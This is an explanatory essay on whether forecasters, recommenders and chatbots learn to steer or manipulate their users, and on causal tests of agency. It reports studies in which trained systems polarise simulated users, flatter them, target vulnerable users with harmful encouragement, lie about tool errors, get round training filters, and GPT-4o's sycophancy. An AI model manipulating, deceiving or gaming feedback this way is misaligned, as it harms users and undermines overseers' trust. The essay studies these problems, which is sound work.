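A counterfactual oracle is one attempt at a consequence-blind predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses language models as predictors that choose each output to be the best prediction possible, not to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would not drive readers away to make later visits easier to predict, but "the best prediction possible" on the news site could still mean either 0.6 or 1.0.

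The stable forecaster shows why consequence-blindness is hard to define. Each training update ignores the forecast's influence, but the data contain the results of that influence, and 0.6 is correct only because the site prints it. A forecaster could reach a similar position through its general knowledge of forecasters. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic that has only a rough, outside view of itself. If a certain machine's gloomy forecasts seem to come true often in its records, it might make a gloomy forecast for that reason, without working out the effects of its own output.

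Training that ignores consequences may also produce a network that takes them into account. In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that supervised learning could produce a network whose own objective is to minimize the recorded loss. If it became capable enough, it might alter the stored answer instead of improving its prediction. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, and expected such a network to pursue a simpler objective that it could specify in terms of its inputs.

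### Whether either forecaster prefers a click

Readers click twice as often after the stable forecaster prints 0.6 as they did without a number, but this doesn't show that the forecaster prefers clicks. Suppose the site replaced its readers with people who ignore the number and click 60% of the time anyway. The stable forecaster would still print 0.6, because it responds to the click rate, not its cause. The optimal forecaster would print 0.6 for the new readers and 1.0 for the old ones. When two groups click at the same rate after seeing 0.6, only the optimal forecaster's output depends on how the number affects them.

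That qualification matters for the test of counterfactual adaptation. If we halved the original readers' responsiveness to the number and changed nothing else, the stable forecast would fall too, from 0.6 to 0.4. Both forecasters would then appear to adapt to their influence, although one is only tracking the resulting click rate.

The optimal forecaster does not prefer clicks either. It pushes readers towards clicking or not clicking, depending on which makes them more predictable. If we lower the readers' starting probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected loss becomes $0.2 + 0.1p$, and the best forecast is 0. Readers then click 20% of the time, compared with 40% under the stable forecast. At a starting probability of 0.25, every forecast has the same expected loss.

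The optimal forecaster could have printed a perfectly accurate forecast of 0.6, but it chose one that is wrong by 0.2. If accuracy means that the printed probability matches the true one, this choice can't be explained as a preference for accuracy alone, with no preference about readers.

If accuracy means a low expected loss, the reply is correct but does not exclude a ranking of readers. The term $q(1-q)$ describes the readers and does not contain the forecast. By this measure, readers who click 80% or 20% of the time are better than readers who click half the time, even if the site forecasts all of them perfectly. Predictable readers may be valued only as a means to a low loss, but the ranking still gives the forecaster a reason to influence them. If the site printed 1.0 and readers behaved as they would have after seeing 0.6, the loss would double from 0.20 to 0.40, so the forecaster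 has an instrumental control incentive on the click.

Even the stable forecaster's score depends on whether the reader clicks after the forecast is published. If the forecast is 0.6, the loss is 0.16 if the reader clicks and 0.36 if not. A forecaster that also controlled the size of the headline could therefore improve its score by making the headline larger. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work on experts who manipulate the world after making a forecast. Retraining on recorded clicks doesn't teach the forecaster to do this, because retraining adjusts only the forecast and treats the click as given.

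It is still unclear whether the optimal forecaster itself ranks readers. The comparison between possible outputs could have happened entirely during training, as with the one-line program that always shows the political post.

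## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots trained on user feedback

Suppose a news site installs a new recommender, and a year later its readers are easier to predict. The change may be a by-product of showing people what they are likely to click on, which happens to narrow their tastes. Or training may have rewarded the change. The recommender may also model its readers and pick articles for their effect on those readers.

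The readers may also not have changed. If a recommender learns to show mostly football reports to a reader who already loves football, it has adapted to the reader. The reader's clicks will narrow, because people can click only on what the site shows them, but the reader's tastes may be the same. To show that the recommender changed its readers, researchers have to measure tastes separately from clicks, or compare the readers with similar ones who used a different recommender.

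### Simulated recommenders

Tastes are easy to measure in a simulation, because the experimenters wrote them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one on the same simulated users. Each user has a taste $u_t$, which the simulation represents as a direction on a circle. The recommender shows a list of items $s_t$, and the user picks item $x$ with a probability that depends on how common it is in the list and how well it suits them:

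$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u_t}$$

The product $x^{\top} u_t$ is the user's engagement with the item, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what suits them. Carroll's group let $\beta$ vary with taste, with one peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°, and started the users near 130°. Users whose tastes lie near a peak choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. After each choice, a user's taste moves towards tastes the user expects future lists to satisfy. The simulation therefore has a built-in incentive to make users more predictable.

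Both recommenders learned with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The myopic one counted only the current step's engagement, which the simulation computes before the user's taste moves, so its training did not reward changing that taste. It still pushed users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon recommender, but much less strongly. The long-horizon recommender drove most users' tastes into one small region of the circle. When users saw random lists, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak.

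Carroll and colleagues also asked how engaging each recommender's items would have been for the users as they were at the start, and for the users as they would have become under random lists. They then trained two further recommenders on the sum of all three scores, which penalises a recommender for moving users away from either reference point. The totals over a run were as follows:

| Recommender | Users' actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random lists |
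|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items its users would not have liked before using it. Because the users and the algorithm were the same in both cases, the comparison separates two of the explanations. The drift under the myopic recommender is a by-product, and the additional drift under the long-horizon one comes from training that rewarded drift. The comparison provides less evidence about whether the policy models users. The users all started with similar tastes, and the policy could choose from only six kinds of list, so a fixed schedule of lists might have changed those tastes without any estimate of what each user liked.

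The penalty worked much better on the long-horizon recommender than on the myopic one. Carroll's group describes the penalised myopic recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, since it still optimises the new score only one step at a time. Although a myopic learner has no reason to plan a change in its users, it also can't plan to prevent one.

Developers of a real site can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a network to infer them from past lists and choices and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the network's estimates of the three scores totalled 8.91, while the true total was 6.33. The estimate was too favourable, but it still ranked that recommender far below the penalised one. The method assumes that developers know how people choose items. The group also chose a setting in which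 reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had earlier trained a recommender whose behaviour looks more like a plan. It shows a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each time users see an article from the side they oppose, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender uses Q-learning and is not myopic, because it credits an article with clicks that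 come later in the sequence.

The trained recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the sequence, and the users' reactions revealed their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before showing them mainly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the opposite with right-wing users.

The recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks each time it shows the strong left user a right-wing article. If eight of these articles raised the user's click probability to its maximum, the recommender would lose 2.4 clicks on them and then gain an extra $15 \times 0.35 = 5.25$ from fifteen left-wing articles. A learner with a discount factor of zero would count only the lost clicks.

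This recommender's early articles help identify the user, and the unpopular ones that follow make that user more partisan. It did not steer the centrist user this way, since its articles had no polarising effect on that user, but it used the same three stages on partisan users who were absent from training. This is good evidence that training rewarded making users more partisan and that the policy distinguishes the users on whom this works. But the policy comes from a table that lists, for each history of articles shown and clicked, the expected long-run number of clicks from each possible next article. The table does not represent the user's future opinions separately from those clicks.

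Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test based on counterfactual adaptation. A recommender exploits what they call *user tampering* if the same learning process, in a world where articles had no effect on preferences, would have produced a policy that recommends something different in at least one situation. The test may be too broad, because a myopic recommender that only tracked the click rates of readers it had shifted, as the stable forecaster did, might also meet it. But tracking can't explain why a recommender would show left-wing users the articles they are least likely to click on.

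The two also compared their recommender with a simple rule that picks articles at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The rule earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising policy when a safer one did about as well. But the random phase also shows users some articles from the opposing side, so we can't tell from the rule's reward how much a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

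### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings much as they train a recommender on clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the procedure with the updated chatbot.

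Conversations had one or two turns, and training counted only the ratings given within each conversation, so the learner was myopic. Within a few training rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drinking, theft or violence. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot praised the plan and advised her on avoiding notice. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

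In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice and a minority, whom they call *gameable*, reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still treating the others appropriately.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could tell users apart by a short profile, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The experimenters removed or replaced this clue in further runs, with gameable users making up half the population:

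- With no profile but a revealing first message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With first messages that gave little away, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.
- With identical first messages, it could judge only by the user's later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
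- With profiles that differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red.

The chatbot learned the colour rule faster than the rule about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious. A policy can therefore target vulnerable people without any concept of vulnerability, as long as some feature of the input correlates with the ratings.

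The therapy users don't change in any lasting way. Each one-turn conversation starts from a profile and message the experimenters prepared in advance and ends with the rating, so nothing the chatbot does can make the next user more gullible. The chatbot is therefore adapting to users whose approval is easy to win rather than steering its inputs. Williams's group makes a similar distinction, calling the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in the user's preferences or values.

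Another set of conversations comes closer to changing the user. The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as online bingo or smoking. After the chatbot gives its advice, the simulation determines whether the user takes the risk. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. The training did reward an effect on the user, although it counted effects only up to the second turn. The experimenters concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well so reliably.

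Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, the first of two kinds of safeguard tested, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model.

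The second safeguard was a separate language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about errors. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they should travel given the weather, and the filter often failed to remove these conversations. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed.

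To find out whether the chatbot was manipulating users on purpose, Williams and colleagues let one trained version write private notes before it replied. They gave it the same user with and without the traits of a gameable user. The advice changed with the traits, which is solid evidence that the chatbot uses what it can infer about the user. The notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. They are harder to interpret, because the experimenters needed an extreme prompt to get detailed notes and a language model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer. Williams and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have absorbed the excuses it had learned to offer users.

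In exploratory runs that counted ratings over up to ten steps, the group found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, although longer horizons might be expected to lead to more of it. The group attributes this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that a longer horizon is harmless.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in a product with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

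According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI updates its models with reinforcement learning that rates individual responses on several reward signals. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

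The explanation fits the simulated experiments well, since flattery gets a good rating within a single step. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general. In those cases the model may have been adapting to stored information about the user. OpenAI did not report measuring whether users' beliefs or habits changed, or whether the model anticipated such changes. Neither the changes nor the anticipation is needed to explain why the model became more agreeable.

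The decision to release the update worked as a further round of selection. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, looked good. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it launched the update because those users liked it. This resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which copied the learners that scored best. Usage patterns depend on whether people come back, so a company that repeatedly chose models this way could favour those that change their users, even if training credited each response only with its own rating. A single launch is not enough to show that this happened.

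In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might well discourage flattery that users later regret. But if training rewards a response based on how satisfied the user is a month later, it also rewards responses that make the user easier to satisfy by then. The longer horizon would expose the model to an incentive that was hidden when single responses were rated.

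### Field experiments on ranking algorithms

Researchers can test whether ranking algorithms change users by randomly assigning people to different feeds. This is a separate question from how companies train the algorithms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run on the social network X in the summer of 2023. X offered an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. The researchers paid US users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

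People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed became more engaged with X than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and some of their opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The algorithm had no significant effect on party allegiance, hostility between supporters of different parties, or well-being.

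People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed conservative posts and posts by political activists more often than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

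Another team used a browser extension to reorder the posts in people's X feeds for ten days, without the company's involvement. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that just over 1,200 people took part, some of whom saw more posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes and some fewer. Their polarisation changed by an amount that would previously have taken at least three years. Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, describes the evidence as directly causal. The researchers set the ranking rule themselves, so these attitudes changed without any learner being rewarded for polarising people.

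Older experiments mostly found nothing. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment only switched an algorithm off. If the algorithm mainly influences which accounts people follow, that influence would persist after the switch, and the experiment would miss it. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so stopped seeing posts from those accounts, did find some political effects.

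The new accounts that people followed on X are an auto-induced distributional shift if the algorithm uses them to choose later posts. The experiment doesn't establish input steering, because it didn't test whether the changed users became easier to predict or to engage. Random assignment to a feed also doesn't show why X's system ranks posts as it does. The company might have trained it on immediate reactions or on long-term use, or its owner's preferences might have shaped it directly. To learn whether training rewarded the change in users or the change was a by-product, a platform would have to train two rankings that differed only in time horizon and randomly assign users to them, as Carroll's group did with simulated users. Outside researchers can't run that experiment if they can only choose between X's two feeds or reorder posts in a browser.

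## Whether the training process or the trained policy is the agent

We would expect a recommender that prefers a predictable audience to choose different articles if its usual ones made readers less predictable. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. When a learner steers its own inputs, the trained policy often fails this test of *counterfactual adaptation*, while the process that trained it passes.

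The proposal draws on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Only the firm is an agent, even though both may produce the best possible result.

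We can't make this distinction from a record of what a system did. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if its behaviour is highly compressible once we assume that it optimises some objective. Kenton's group objects that this definition could count the rock as an agent. The definition also fails for systems with only a few possible behaviours, because those behaviours already have very short descriptions. The agents in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma are close to this case, since each one's policy is a single number.

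### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

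$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.3. If $q$ fell to 0.1, the two figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would go left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice became so slippery that $p$ fell below one half.

The causal graph has nodes for the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and the cheese it gets, $U$. Each has a mechanism node for the rule that determines it. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. The policy changes with the other two, so arrows run from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

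Moving the cheese can show whether the mouse adapts only if the mouse has a chance to learn from the move. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If experimenters move the cheese to the left for all rounds, the mouse can learn to go left. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, because the mouse can take it into account when settling on a policy. If they move the cheese for a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will go right as usual. This is a *post-policy* intervention, and the mouse's failure to respond is not evidence either way about whether it is an agent.

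Two further checks separate goals from means and decisions from other variables. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affected anything, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was. The method would not classify a variable as a decision if its mechanism kept responding in that case, because something other than the variable's consequences would be causing the change.

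### Thermostats, frozen policies and actor-critic systems

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.

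Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Most trained policies would be different only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They concede that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

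In an actor-critic system, adaptation is divided between two parts. If the critic's estimate for an action $a$ is $Q(a)$ and the actor takes action $A$, the actor's utility is $Q(A)$, whereas the critic's is

$$-(R - Q(A))^2$$

where $R$ is the actual reward. Suppose that on a news site run this way, lurid headlines begin to repel readers. The critic has to change its estimates to keep them accurate, so its policy depends on how actions affect the state of the world. If we held the estimates at their old values, the actor would have no reason to change, because the lurid headlines would still have the highest rating. Normally the actor does change, but only because the critic's estimates have. An analyst who tested the actor alone would find a system indifferent to readers, although the two parts together choose headlines for their effect on them.

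### Applying the test to input steering

To apply the test to Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, we can change the bonus for having cooperated on the previous step from 1 to some other amount $b$, and leave the immediate cost of cooperating as it is. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$, and did so on the previous step as well, then earns on average

$$bp - \tfrac{p}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

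With the original bonus, the formula rises with $p$, so selection between agents favours cooperation. If cooperating no longer improves the next round, $b$ is 0 and the formula falls with $p$, so selection favours defection. Population-based training should therefore produce a different policy. Plain myopic gradient training should produce the same policy as before, since it teaches the agent to defect whatever the bonus. By Kenton's test, only the population under selection adapts to the effect of a move on the next round. The plain learner does adapt to immediate reward, so the test can count it as an agent with respect to that reward but not with respect to the next round.

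If we freeze one cooperative agent from the population and remove the bonus, it keeps cooperating and earns −1 per step, although it could earn −0.5 by defecting. Its policy does not adapt, unlike the training process that produced it.

Removing the bonus is an imperfect experiment because it also lowers what cooperators earn. The stable forecaster showed that a system can appear to adapt to its influence when it is only tracking a rate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a cleaner comparison. Under its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good as the one it chose, once that other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

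In the game, we can guarantee the bonus by paying it at every step, whatever the agent did before. A constant cooperator then earns 0 per step, exactly as it did originally. But an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ now earns $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{p}{2}$ on average, so selection favours defection. The population's policy thus depends on what cooperation brings about, and not just on how much cooperators earn. The results for the three versions of the game are as follows:

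| | Bonus for past cooperation | No bonus | Bonus at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain myopic training | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Population under selection | Often cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Frozen cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The results for the two training methods in the first column come from experiments by Krueger and colleagues. They did not run the other two versions, so the results for those are predictions from the reward formula.

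The Q-learning agents that cooperated with a discount factor of zero would also pass. Without the bonus, cooperating would always earn −1 and defecting −0.5, so their averages would no longer be misleading and they would learn to defect. Training can therefore adapt to an effect its designers did not mean it to account for.

The same reasoning applies to the news site where an outer loop selected a football-only recommender because that recommender drove away a reader who followed politics. If readers came back whatever they saw, the outer loop would select the recommender that matched articles to readers, which would score 0.6 against 0.4. An inner loop that credited the first article only with its own click would learn to show the election report whether or not the articles affected who came back. A frozen copy of the football-only recommender would keep showing football reports.

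If the site's developers stopped all training, nothing would adapt to who comes back anymore, but the frozen recommender would still drive politics followers away. If they replaced the recommender and left the outer loop running, the loop might well select another one like the old one.

### Systems that keep learning

The distinction between process and policy is less clear for a system that learns while in use. Kenton and colleagues discuss a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the reward each one brings. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. They collapse the repeated rounds into a single graph, in which an arrow runs from the rule for rewards to the algorithm's policy. In this graph, the algorithm is an agent even though it has no separate training process.

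For a recommender that its developers retrain every night, the answer depends on how long a change in readers' behavior lasts, so there is no fixed boundary between the policy and the training process. If readers respond differently for one afternoon, the change ends before the policy can adapt, which makes it a post-policy intervention. If they respond differently for a month, retraining can adapt the policy to the change, which makes it a pre-policy intervention.

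Continual learning also makes it easier to mistake tracking an audience for steering it. Suppose the nightly training credits each article only with its own click. If election reports start to attract football fans, the recommender will soon show more football because its readers have changed. To test whether it chooses articles for their effect on the audience, experimenters would have to change that effect while keeping the audience the same. They could, for instance, bring in the same mix of readers every day regardless of what the site had shown.

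### Policies that can be told about a change

A language model may be able to adapt without further training. Suppose a user describes an accident and the model advises calling an ambulance. If the user had added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model, with the same weights (the internal numbers set by training), might have advised keeping the injured person warm instead. The added message guarantees the outcome that the original advice might have been meant to bring about, so comparing the two replies would be a way to run Ward's test using text. Ward and colleagues intend their definition to be used for inferring intentions from the behaviour of both language models and reinforcement learners.

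Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour when told that their actions have different consequences. By the same standard, a language model that did this would count as an agent without its training process, even though its weights were fixed. One could object that the model's policy has not changed, because a policy maps inputs to outputs and the message is just another input, as a colder room is to a thermostat. But a message can describe how actions work, whereas temperature is a fact about the room's current state, so an ordinary thermostat can't be told that the heater now cools.

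The chatbot that learned to give harmful advice to people whose favourite colour was red is closer to the thermostat in this respect. It responded to a clue about the user, so if those users began to rate harmful advice badly, a frozen copy would presumably keep giving it unless something in the conversation revealed the change.

One successful response is weak evidence, because a policy might have memorised what to do when it reads a particular sentence. Success across many unfamiliar changes would be stronger evidence. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. But its theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision does not influence the environment, so they do not directly apply to input steering.

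### The boundary problem

All these verdicts depend on what we include in the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice:

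- where to draw the boundary, for example around a whole neural network or only its last few layers;
- which causal variables to use in deciding where an action originates;
- what makes a goal meaningful, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have that as its goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The last choice affects whether a trained policy counts as adaptive. A policy that gives different articles to different readers is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we view it as a fixed function that always treats the same input the same way. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a reason to prefer one over another. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

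Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables. Their example is a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of its readings. If a model includes all three, the method labels the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out only accuracy, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. They find none of these labelings unreasonable. Whichever variables the model includes, someone did decide to build the thermometer to get accurate readings.

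Some answers are still better than others. Once we have chosen the variables, an experiment determines whether the policy responds, and the broken thermostat fails this test because it would do the same thing whatever its setting led to. Our purpose also limits the choice. We should test the policy alone if we want to predict what a frozen recommender will do when readers change, but include the training process and any selection among versions if we want to predict what next year's recommender will be like.

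A wide boundary does make the test easy to pass. If a plumber picks out a rock to block a pipe, the rock and the plumber pass as one system, because the plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe. One remedy is to look for the smallest system that still adapts. In the plumber's case, that system doesn't include the rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is the population and the rule for copying successful agents, and the designers need not have wanted any cooperation.

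Finding the boundary in a real machine may be harder than these examples suggest. Commenting on a post by Kenton and colleagues about their work, Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind the incentive framework, objected that someone must sort the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables before the method can be used. For a physical system, this means deciding what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of its influence. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a practical way of doing so. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that in a repeated game it follows naturally from the ordinary variables, as it does for the bandit algorithm. He considers the work valuable mainly because it clarifies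 concepts, whether or not anyone can run the procedure on a real system.

### Whether adaptation is enough for preference

Carey also asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that both would be different if the species had evolved in a different world, so they inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He distinguished these from what he called "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

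This makes it doubtful that passing the test shows a preference in any ordinary sense. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) replies to this kind of worry by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. It borrows Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Researchers could measure how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how wide a range of changes. The paper places language models at the level of learning from others, since they can learn from a prompt as well as from human text in training. It calls content recommenders "somewhat goal-directed", although they show no drive to preserve themselves.

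A scale of this kind can rank the population above its frozen member, but it doesn't determine where preference begins. The check that separates goals from means is more specific. If every reader on the news site were equally likely to click, the outer loop would gain nothing by replacing politics followers and would stop favouring recommenders that drove them away. So the test supports, at most, the claim that the outer loop has a high score as its goal and a more predictable audience as a means to it. This doesn't rule out a preference about the audience, since people have preferences about means too. But the outer loop compares recommenders by one number each, and nothing in that comparison describes an audience. Kenton and colleagues claim only that counterfactual adaptation is a test for goal-directed influence, and they acknowledge that other writers use "goal-directed" for systems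 with much more demanding abilities, such as self-awareness and planning.

### Frozen policies that plan

The test may also miss systems that do have goals. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that bishops moved like rooks, and nobody updated a chess program that looks many moves ahead. The program would keep planning by the old rules, and the test would treat it like the frozen cooperator, although the program compares future positions and the cooperator only draws a random number.

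Kenton and colleagues can reply that frozen policies generally fail, but not always, and that their method requires changes the policy can respond to. A person who hadn't been told about new rules would also play by the old ones, so a policy's failure to adapt is informative only if the policy could have detected the change. The frozen cooperator takes no inputs, so it will never adapt. A large recommender that reads a long history of a reader's clicks might detect during a single visit that its articles were having a new effect, and choose different ones. If it kept to its usual articles, we still couldn't tell whether it had no aim for its readers or had an aim and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

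## Whether being selected for an effect gives a system a goal

A recommender that no longer adapts may still have its policy because of how earlier copies of that policy affected readers. Biologists use this kind of history to explain what an organ is for. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that cannot pump is defective. By the same reasoning, if an outer loop kept a recommender because it drove off unpredictable readers, then driving them off is the function of its policy. It is less clear that this is also the recommender's goal.

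### Selection of and selection for

*From Toys to Games* describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober uses to illustrate selection. It contains balls of different sizes and colours, and platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy leaves only green balls at the bottom, although it has selected them for their size rather than their colour.

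In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) defines *selection of* and *selection for* a trait in living things. There is *selection of* a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is *selection for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

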